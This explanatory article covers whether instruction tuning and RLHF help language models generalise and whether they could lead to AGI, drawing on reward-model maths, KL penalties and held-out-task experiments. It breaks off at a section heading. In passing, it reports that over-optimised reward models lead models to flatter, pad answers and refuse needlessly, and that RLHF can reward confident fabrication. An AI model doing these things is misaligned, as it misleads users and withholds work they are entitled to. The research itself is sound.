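# Whether alignment training makes language models generalise better, and whether data plus RLHF could reach artificial general intelligence

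## The two questions and the training stages behind them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Developers first train it to predict text from the web, books and code, which produces a *base model*. All later training is called *post-training*. *Alignment training* is the part of post-training that aims to make the model do what people want. It consists mainly of instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to produce answers that score higher according to a second model that predicts human preferences. OpenAI established the standard version of this method in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

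Some researchers hold that alignment training makes a language model both more pleasant to use and better at handling inputs unlike those in its training data. A bolder claim is that enough text and human feedback could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. People who argue about either claim often mean different things by "generalise", "RLHF" or "AGI".

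### One prompt through four stages

In pretraining, a language model sees trillions of tokens of text (five to fifty trillion or more is common now, according to Lambert in *Lecture 1*, the opening lecture of a course on post-training). For each token, the training procedure raises the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. Nothing in this procedure refers to a user who wants something. If a base model is given the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence," it may well continue with another exercise, such as explaining why sunsets are red, because lines like this often appear in lists of homework exercises on the web.

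Lambert gives real outputs for another prompt, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Both models named the right president, George W. Bush, but the base model, Llama 3.1 405B, went on to list the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of that model, gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the base model's problem an "objective mismatch", because the model is trained to capture the statistics of language while its user has a particular goal.

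Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is the first step in correcting the base model's behaviour. People or another model write example answers to many prompts, and the developer trains the base model to reproduce them. The loss is the same as in pretraining but covers only the answer tokens. The model now responds to the sky prompt with an explanation instead of more homework, though the quality varies between samples. In Lambert's illustration, one answer cites Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and another cites the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff".

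The third stage leaves the model's answers as they are and builds a judge. An annotator sees the two sky explanations side by side and picks the first. From many such choices the developer trains a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the winner of a paired comparison:

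P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer the annotator preferred, y⁻ the answer the annotator rejected, and r the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that it can serve as a probability. Training then minimises the *pairwise preference loss*:

Loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Suppose the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 2.0 and the vague answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the Rayleigh answer is about 82%, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70, and training would raise the Rayleigh answer's score relative to the vague answer's. Adding 100 to both scores would change neither the prediction nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference. A reward model's scores are therefore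 meaningful only in comparison with its scores for other answers to the same prompt.

In the last stage the developer lets the instruction-tuned model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Training on answers that the model itself has just produced is *on-policy* training. The objective is to find the model π that maximises

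J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

E is the average over prompts x from a dataset and the answers y that π generates. The reference model π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the instruction-tuned one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the answers π generates, and it grows as the new model drifts from the old one. The number β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) used β = 0.05. With that value, an answer that the tuned model is twenty times as likely to generate as the reference model incurs a penalty of 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15 points of reward. This is small compared with the gap of 1.5 between the two sky answers, so the Rayleigh answer displaces the vague one, and similar answers do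 the same for other prompts.

Training includes a *KL penalty* because the reward model only approximates human judgment. If training optimises too hard for the reward model's score, the language model learns to give high-scoring answers that read badly. Lambert lists padding, flattery and needless refusals among the usual results. The penalty also gives the objective an exact solution, which much of the theory about feedback training relies on.

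The experiments often use two shortcuts. *Best-of-N* sampling draws N answers from the model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without training the model further. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers. In its basic form, DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, so it is not on-policy.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can use nearly the same optimisation as RLHF, but its reward comes from a program that checks the answer, with no human preference involved. The program might compare the final number in a maths problem or run tests on a piece of code. A program can also check whether an answer about the US president in 2006 names George W. Bush, but no simple program can check whether an explanation of why the sky is blue is clear, and researchers developed RLHF for cases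 like this. Lambert identifies the main difficulty of RLHF as over-optimisation of an imperfect judge, and that of RLVR as whether practice on checkable problems helps with anything else. Modern developers use both methods, often on the same model, so an improvement in the finished model does not by itself show which method produced it.

### Three meanings of "generalises better"

Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on other Reddit posts and on news articles. The Reddit test posts are *in-distribution* because they come from the same source as the training examples, while the news articles are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). Saying that one model generalises better than another in such a test could mean that it writes better news summaries, or that its score drops less from Reddit to news. This drop, the in-distribution score minus the OOD score, is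 called the *generalisation gap*.

A model's score on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and the gap between its in-distribution and OOD scores can rank two models differently. Suppose model A scores 60 in distribution and 40 OOD, while model B scores 50 and 35. Model A does better on the unfamiliar inputs by 5 points, but model B has the smaller gap, 15 points against 20. Someone who has to summarise news should choose A. But if B is a model after supervised fine-tuning and A is the same model after RLHF, then RLHF added 10 points on familiar inputs and 5 on unfamiliar ones, so only half of the improvement carried over. That matters to a researcher who wants to know whether RLHF teaches something more general than imitation does. The gap is a flawed measure on its own, however, because a model that scores 10 everywhere has a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in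 practice, with RLHF ahead on the absolute OOD score but mixed results on measures that allow for in-distribution performance.

The remaining meaning is transfer to a different kind of task. If training on preferences between summaries made a model better at arithmetic, neither its news score nor its gap would show the improvement. Alignment training can also make a model worse at other tasks, and this loss is called an *alignment tax*. Transfer matters most for AGI, because a general system has to do tasks that aren't in the fine-tuning set. It is also the furthest from what a test on shifted inputs measures, since a model can summarise newspaper articles as well as Reddit posts and still have learned nothing except summarising.

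"Out-of-distribution" in these experiments nearly always means unlike the *fine-tuning* data. The base model has almost certainly read many news articles, so when a fine-tuned model handles them well, pretraining may be part of the reason. Kirk and colleagues began their study by observing that nobody knew whether the broad competence of deployed models came from the fine-tuning method, the size of the model or the variety of its data. A fair test has to hold the base model fixed and vary only the training that comes after. The reward model also has to generalise. Chaudhari and colleagues warn that, with limited feedback, it can assign wrong scores to inputs it never saw in training, and the language model then learns from those scores.

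### Two readings of "data plus RLHF"

On the narrow reading, "data" means text that humans wrote, and the reward comes from a model of human preferences. InstructGPT nearly fits this description. According to Lambert, it used roughly 10,000 example answers, 100,000 preference comparisons and 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, in addition to the pretraining text. On the broad reading, "data" means any data, including what models generate for themselves, and "RLHF" is used loosely for reinforcement learning on any reward, whether it comes from a unit test, a proof checker, a game score or another model.

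The narrow recipe's knowledge starts from what people wrote down, and its reward can capture only the distinctions people make when they compare outputs. If annotators cannot tell a sound proof from a subtly broken one, their choices carry no information about soundness. This limit does not rule out the narrow recipe, because judging is often easier than doing. Most people can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either, so a model trained on their judgments could in principle write better poems than any of them. How far that advantage extends is a hard empirical question.

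The broad recipe is not limited by human judges wherever another reliable reward exists. But as a hypothesis it excludes little, because almost any way of training a neural network uses some data and some reward. Answering "yes" on the broad reading is therefore close to saying that machine learning can produce AGI, and it leaves open whether human feedback contributed much.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates the difference between the broad and narrow readings. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI also described Astra as its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. So even if Brockman is right, Astra is evidence for the broad reading and not for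 the narrow one. Many cases fall in between. Lambert notes that much of today's "human" feedback comes from AI systems, and those systems learned their standards partly from human text and preferences. Strictly speaking, training on this feedback falls outside the narrow recipe, but it still relies indirectly on human judgment.

### What would count as AGI

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a phrase Franzen (2026) quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. The criterion is the work a system does, so a system with strange gaps in its abilities could qualify if it outperformed people in most jobs. High test scores would not be enough if a person had to steer the system.

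For Google DeepMind, a system counts as AGI if it can do everything the human brain can do cognitively, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also reports that Shane Legg, the laboratory's co-founder, thought it premature to declare AGI achieved. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Legg, turn this cognitive standard into a measurement procedure. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and social cognition. A system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education take the same tests, producing a profile of the share of people the system beats in each faculty. The framework has no single pass mark. A system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half the sample, and one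 at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in it, although Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even then. They expect a system that falls below the median in even one faculty to struggle with at least some real-world situations.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicitly numerical definition, in which AGI matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests, and weights each at 10%, so that AGI requires a score of 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but 0% in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what it learns. Both scores predate the models of 2026, but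 the zero is directly relevant to the narrow recipe. RLHF changes a model's weights during training, and more human comparisons would not by themselves give the model a way to store new information afterwards.

The overall score depends heavily on how the ten scores are combined. A plain average lets strength in mathematics make up for a missing memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares several ways of averaging, on the grounds that a severe deficit in one ability tends to impair the whole. Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's 57% would drop to zero because at least one of its scores is zero. Even full marks would not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, since the ability-by-ability definition leaves out autonomous agency, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out.

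Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He treats generality and ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models could be general without being very good. He traces their generality to next-word prediction, which would mean that pretraining produced AGI and that human feedback was not necessary.

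AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that Brockman's statement included no definition or threshold. His disagreement with Legg may therefore be partly about words. Even if they agreed on a test, that would not settle the question about RLHF. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system accomplishes, not how, and they recommend testing the whole system with its tools and surrounding software. That software can greatly affect the score. AGI Society cites results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, of 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The weights were the same in both runs, so the difference did not come from any stage of training.

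## What theory says feedback training can change in a pretrained model

Reinforcement learning is slower and harder to get working than supervised fine-tuning, so developers need a reason to expect that scoring a model's answers will teach it things that good example answers do not. Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, gave three reasons: questions have many valid answers, negative feedback carries information that examples lack, and imitation can teach a model to make things up. Goldberg took the last argument from a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Goldberg counts any method that scores a model's own answers as reinforcement learning, so the arguments cover both RLHF and RLVR.

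### Why feedback might teach more than examples

When a model learns to reproduce one explanation of why the sky is blue, the training loss penalises every other wording, including equally correct ones the model was already likely to produce. A scorer can accept any correct wording. Goldberg finds this argument intuitive but doubts that it matters much, because supervised fine-tuning works well in practice.

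The argument from negative feedback is stronger. Example answers show a learner only what is right, so a careless teacher can leave out the examples that would expose a wrong rule. Suppose the right answers are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit. If the learner sees only right answers, then however many it sees, the largest so far might be the limit, or there might be no limit. If the teacher also shows numbers marked as wrong, the learner can assume there is no limit until one of them proves otherwise, and in the long run it will be right either way.

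A language model hallucinates when it produces fluent but false statements. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a program that learns only from true statements cannot detect whether a model hallucinates, for most collections of possible worlds. If the program learns from statements labelled true or false, it can do so for every countable collection. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) similarly concludes that a generator given both valid and invalid examples can cover the full range of valid outputs without producing invalid ones.

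These theorems allow unlimited data and computation and assume that the labels are always right, which human feedback can't guarantee. They also support the use of negative examples, but not reinforcement learning in particular, since a developer can train on a fixed list of labelled mistakes. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that during a critical phase of training, one additional negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as one positive example.

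Goldberg's main argument applies to questions that a model has to answer from memory, such as "What are common causes of flu?", and not to summarising a supplied text or writing a story. According to The Decoder, Schulman's example was a fine-tuning question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. The annotator who writes the correct answer, *Solo*, can't tell whether the model saw it in pretraining. If it did, the example teaches the model to report what it knows. If not, the example teaches it to produce a plausible title for a film it knows nothing about.

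Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had made a more general version of the argument. A human demonstrator acts on information that the model lacks. The model can imitate the demonstrator only by guessing that information and then acting as confidently as if it had observed it. Conversely, a model with information that its demonstrator lacks learns to act as if it didn't have it.

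Reinforcement learning can in principle remove the incentive to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. A guess with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is above 75%, so the best policy is to answer in those cases and otherwise say "I don't know". Training this way doesn't require anyone to find out beforehand which facts the model knows.

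Human feedback supplies a much cruder reward than this. Schulman pointed out that a reward model trained on rankings gives no effective signal of how much better one answer is than another. Annotators may also lack the information to check a claim, and then they approve "what's convincing, what sounds right". If they don't notice that a confident answer is made up, it earns a high score, and RLHF also teaches the model to make things up.

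### Testing the argument about invention

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the imitation half of the argument. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each of a large set of factual questions 170 times with varying prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

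The model took much longer to learn the unknown facts than the known ones, and the unknown facts did little harm until it had learned them. After that, accuracy on new questions fell almost linearly. By the linear fit, once the model had learned the whole dataset, one made up entirely of unknown facts would lower accuracy by about 8 points, while one of known facts would raise it by about 7. The effect also extended to kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data, with slopes of about 3 points each way. In the most extreme run, Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts until the model had memorised them all. Its accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly was then 56%, compared with 96% when they stopped early.

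The model could have learned a habit of guessing, which would produce this result, though other explanations are possible. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts. Some of the errors may therefore be specific new facts that the model gives in the wrong context.

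Goldberg concluded that truthful answering requires reinforcement learning, but an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues points the other way. They took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". Without this change, a model whose training was stopped early answered every test question and got 57% of them wrong. With it, the model answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right, so overall it got 36% right, got 22% wrong and left the rest unanswered. Supervised training can therefore teach a model to abstain. But it worked here because the researchers had already sampled the model 170 times per question to find out what it knew, and Goldberg said annotators lack that information.

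A reader commenting on Goldberg's essay objected to the other half of the argument, that RLHF makes models invent less. The reader cited a chart in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which the supervised models made things up less often than the RLHF models. Another reader replied that the chart pools three model sizes, and that the supervised model does better only at 175 billion parameters, and only slightly. This reply weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because the largest model is the most similar to the systems people later used. A better defence is that the chart covers only tasks such as summarisation, where the prompt contains all the information needed, and Goldberg had excluded those tasks.

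The same paper has results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. These are closer to Goldberg's case because the model has to answer from memory. With the standard question-and-answer prompt, feedback training came out ahead at every size:

| Answers both true and informative | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
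|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27% | 25% | 27% |
| RLHF | 52% | 57% | 75% |
| RLHF with some continued pretraining (InstructGPT) | 29% | 46% | 69% |

Other prompts gave mixed results. When Ouyang and colleagues added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, 85% of the largest supervised model's answers were true, compared with 61% for InstructGPT. But only 21% of the supervised model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 32% for InstructGPT.

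Neither commenter mentioned that the comparison also involves different amounts of supervised training. The supervised models went through the example answers 16 times, while the RLHF models started from versions that had gone through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. Gekhman and colleagues found that the damage from unknown facts appears late in fine-tuning, so the lighter supervised stage may account for part of RLHF's advantage. InstructGPT's results therefore give Goldberg's argument some support on questions answered from memory, but they cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of less imitation.

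### The best outcome the objective allows

Goldberg noticed a problem with teaching a model to abstain by reinforcement learning: if the model never writes "I don't know", the scorer never gets a chance to reward it. The same is true of any other behaviour, and the mathematics of the KL-penalised objective shows how much the starting probability matters. Written out for a single prompt, as sums over all possible answers y, that objective is

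J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

Now define a new distribution π\*, which multiplies each answer's old probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[ π\*(y) / π₀(y) ] + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective leaves

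J(π) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar short proof.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret KL-penalised training as a Bayesian update in which the starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

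For two answers a and b, the constant Z cancels:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [ π₀(a) / π₀(b) ] · exp( [ r(a) − r(b) ] / β )

Suppose one good answer scores 1 point more than every alternative. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that means annotators would prefer it 73% of the time. If its prior probability is 0.001 and β is 0.1, training multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to 96%. Other values give very different results:

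| Prior probability | β | Odds multiplied by | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 22,000 | 96% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.002% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.05 | 490 million | 33% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | over 99.9% |

Feedback training can thus turn an answer that users would almost never have seen into the usual answer, without teaching the model anything that was not already in its distribution. But if the good answer has a prior probability of one in a billion and β = 0.1, it still appears only about once in 45,000 attempts after training.

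The last two rows matter because developers use values of β that small. Kirk and colleagues used 0.05, and Ouyang and colleagues got their best human ratings at about 0.01 to 0.02. At those settings, the penalty would hardly stop a one-in-a-billion answer from becoming dominant. The practical limit is then whether the model produces such an answer during training. Ouyang and colleagues trained on about 256,000 sampled answers. Even if every sample had a one-in-a-billion chance of being the good answer, the chance of seeing it once would be about 1 in 4,000.

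### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu (2026) build on this result in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. *Elicitation* makes a model more reliable at something it could already produce, while *creation* enables it to produce something it could not produce before. Because a language model gives almost every string of text some probability above zero, Li and Liu limit what it "could already produce" to its *accessible support*, the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Elicitation redistributes probability inside this set, and creation enlarges the set.

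They distinguish four regimes. In the first, *demonstration-covered elicitation*, the base model already produces the behaviour fairly often and the training data contain many examples of it. A typical case is answering in a requested format. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF may then give similar results, since both make an already common behaviour more frequent.

In *tail reweighting*, the behaviour is rare but appears with enough samples, like the answer with prior probability 0.001. Benchmark scores can jump in this case, and Li and Liu warn that such a jump is easy to mistake for a new ability. The relevant evidence is whether the base model also succeeds when given many attempts, which later experiments tested.

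*Barrier-crossing discovery* covers behaviours that depend on a chain of unlikely steps. If a model gets each step of a 30-step proof right half the time, it produces a complete proof about once in a billion attempts. A procedure that checks each step and keeps the correct ones would need about 60 single-step attempts. Li and Liu count this as creation and attribute it to the change in how the system searches.

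Finally, in *unsupported regimes*, neither the examples nor the model's own samples contain the behaviour. For example, a model with no search tool cannot report the result of an experiment run after its training data ended unless it is given new information, however many answers an annotator ranks.

Whether training elicits existing abilities or creates new ones does not depend simply on whether it uses imitation or reinforcement learning. A supervised model can gain new abilities if its example answers come from a stronger model or a long search, while RLHF with a strong KL penalty may only reweight outputs the model could already produce. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can take part in creating abilities, but they credit the search, tools or new information that accompany the reward. This distinction is partly a matter of definition, because on-policy training is itself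 a kind of search. Once the model has learned to produce a useful first step, it samples second steps that it would hardly ever have reached before.

The distinction also depends on the sampling budget. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no unique estimator, and a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 samples is inside it for someone who draws a million samples but outside it for someone who draws a hundred. The claim that RLHF only elicits behaviour is therefore incomplete without a stated sampling budget. Elicitation can also make a large practical difference. A user who asks once will find a model that is right 96% of the time far more useful than one that is right 0.1% of the time.

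### Where the derivation stops applying

The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, but real training is finite. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) showed how much this matters by training models to produce one exact film quotation. At first they rewarded only the exact quotation. Qwen2-7B, which started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned the quotation.

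Clay and colleagues then rewarded partial success, measured by the number of edits separating an answer from the target. When this reward was dense and correct enough, training could teach behaviour that had a negligible probability at the start. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that enough starting probability on good answers is necessary and sufficient for post-training to succeed. Clay and colleagues say it is necessary only when rewards are sparse. Their tasks were deliberately simple, though, and the edit-distance reward worked because they already knew the exact answer.

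RLHF lies somewhere in between. A reward model scores every answer, so a half-good explanation can score higher than a bad one, and the language model can improve in stages. But the scores reflect progress only as far as annotators can recognise it.

The KL penalty may also be weak or absent, and then the formula gives little guidance about where training will stop. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping when the model has drifted a certain distance. For the same drift, a penalty can produce a higher reward-model score than early stopping, but no more of the quality that the score is meant to measure. Developers can also loosen the constraint by making the trained model the new reference after each round. Two ideal rounds at β = 0.1 then have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.05, which in the example above raises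 the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer from 0.002% to 33%.

Even with a penalty in place, the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution exactly. Korbak and colleagues add that their account doesn't explain why average reward in real RLHF runs grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Gao raised the separate problem that the penalty is the same for useful and useless changes of equal size. Learning to admit ignorance is therefore penalised like any other change, so a penalty strong enough to prevent exploitation of the reward model may also preserve overconfidence.

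Tools change the starting distribution. Without a search engine, a base model may have almost no chance of naming the winner of yesterday's election. With a search engine, it only needs to write a sensible query and copy the name from the results, and both steps may already be fairly likely. Feedback can then make the model search more consistently, but the name still comes from the search results.

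The derivation treats every prompt separately, which is its most important gap for the question of generalisation. It gives the ideal distribution of answers for each training prompt but doesn't cover other prompts. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on summaries of Reddit posts will also change its summaries of news articles, for better or worse. Two networks could match the ideal distribution on every training prompt and still differ widely on new ones.

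Ouyang and colleagues saw some of this spillover in InstructGPT. Their fine-tuning data were more than 96% English and contained little code, yet the model could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about programs. However, it often replied in English to instructions in other languages, and the researchers showed these abilities with hand-picked prompts without measuring them. The base model, GPT-3, could do the same tasks with more careful prompting, so fine-tuning probably spread the habit of following instructions rather than adding new knowledge of French or programming.

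## Experiments on instruction tuning and unseen tasks

To measure how far training on some tasks carries over to others, researchers train a model on some types of task and test it on a type they left out. Hand-picked examples such as InstructGPT's French answers can't show this. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) ran such a test at Google with a model they named FLAN, described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. The claim that instruction tuning makes language models generalise better comes largely from their results.

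### Holding out whole types of task

Wei and colleagues started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turn an example into an instruction, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". For each test cluster, they tuned a fresh copy of the model on the other clusters and tested it on the one left out.

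One cluster of datasets covers natural language inference, the task of determining whether one passage follows from another. For the test on this cluster, Wei and colleagues tuned a copy of the model without any inference datasets. They also excluded paraphrase detection because it is too similar to inference.

FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in the prompt (the *zero-shot* setting). On 10 of them, it also beat GPT-3 when only GPT-3 had worked examples (the *few-shot* setting). These counts use whichever FLAN template did best on a separate development set, and the two systems have different base models. In a cleaner comparison, FLAN also beat untuned LaMDA-PT, its own base model, on most datasets. The exceptions are tasks that already resemble pretraining, where the model only has to continue the text and an instruction adds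 little. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, many of which are written as unfinished text.

As Wei and colleagues raised the number of training clusters from one to seven, the average score on three held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. In another test they removed the instructions, either training on bare inputs and outputs or putting only the dataset's name in front of each input. Both versions did substantially worse on held-out tasks, so training on many tasks doesn't explain the whole gain.

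Model size mattered most. Tuning helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but it lowered scores on held-out tasks for those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 tasks might use up the capacity a small model needs to follow new instructions. Later experiments with small models make that doubtful as a general rule.

### More tasks, and the distance to direct training

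*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) used the same design with far more tasks. Its 88 contributors assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Each task has a definition, averaging 57 words compared with about 8 in FLAN, and most have examples of right and wrong outputs. Wang and colleagues held out twelve categories for testing, containing 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. They also dropped every training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English experiments. They tuned T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion parameters, on these tasks and called the result Tk-Instruct.

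They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how far the sequence of words in an answer matches a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | English tasks | Tasks in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the output of an example in the prompt | 28.5 | 50.3 |
| T5, untuned (11 billion parameters) | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-3, untuned (175 billion) | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| InstructGPT (175 billion) | 52.1 | 52.8 |
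| Tk-Instruct (11 billion; 13 billion for other languages) | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| Direct training on the test tasks | 74.3 | 94.0 |

For the last row, Wang and colleagues estimated a performance ceiling by training a model on 1,000 examples of each test task. In English, tuning on other tasks closed about 72% of the gap between untuned T5 and that ceiling. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit of instruction tuning, because untuned T5 scored barely higher than a method that copies an example's output. In the other languages, Tk-Instruct scored 28 points below direct training. InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 is harder to interpret, because OpenAI has not released its training data and Wang and colleagues couldn't check whether the data overlapped with their test tasks.

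Adding training tasks helped more than adding examples per task. Each doubling of the number of tasks added roughly the same number of points, while the score stopped improving beyond 64 examples per task. A T5 model with 770 million parameters scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, about the same as a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 128 tasks. The smaller model also scored far above the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5, so small models can gain on unseen tasks. The setup differed from FLAN's in its architecture, its number of tasks and its use of worked examples in the prompt, and no experiment has isolated which of these made the difference.

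Transfer between kinds of instruction was weaker. A model trained on pairs of worked examples scored 49.3 when given two examples at test time, but only 22.4 when given a written definition instead. Training on both kinds together largely fixed this. The models seem to have learned how to use the kind of prompt they were trained on rather than how to work out what a user wants in general.

### Whether tuned models use the instructions

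Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this suspicion by altering the instructions. They tuned the 770-million-parameter T5 on several versions of Wang and colleagues' tasks. In one version, they reduced the definition of each classification task to a list of permitted labels and deleted the definitions of all other tasks. In another, they kept the definitions but replaced the worked example with one that had the right format and a wrong answer.

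Models trained and tested with the stripped definitions scored almost as well as models given the full ones. Training with incorrect examples also did little harm with up to 50 training examples per task. At 200 per task, models trained with correct examples scored slightly higher.

Kung and Peng then compared the tuned model with a program that picks a permitted label at random:

| Classification tasks | Answers that were permitted labels | Correct answers |
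|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5 | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5 after one training example per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random choice among permitted labels | 100% | 42.6% |

Learning to reply with a label could therefore account for the whole 30-point gain. With 200 training examples per task, accuracy rose to 52%, about nine points above guessing, so the model learned something beyond the format from the larger dataset.

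When Kung and Peng stripped the definitions, the prompt still contained two correct worked examples from which the model could infer the task. When they falsified the example, the definition was still accurate. The model could do without one source or the other, but it may have needed at least one of them, so these experiments don't show that it ignored what the tasks were about. FLAN's zero-shot prompts had no worked examples, which may help explain why Wei and colleagues found instructions so important.

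Larger or differently trained models also relied more on definitions. Kung and Peng tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a Meta base model, and it lost about 3 points with stripped definitions on both classification and text generation. They also tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers had tuned on varied instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. Without any tuning on these tasks, Alpaca lost 3 points on classification with stripped definitions but nearly 10 on generation, where the whole definition was removed.

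### Familiar instructions in new words

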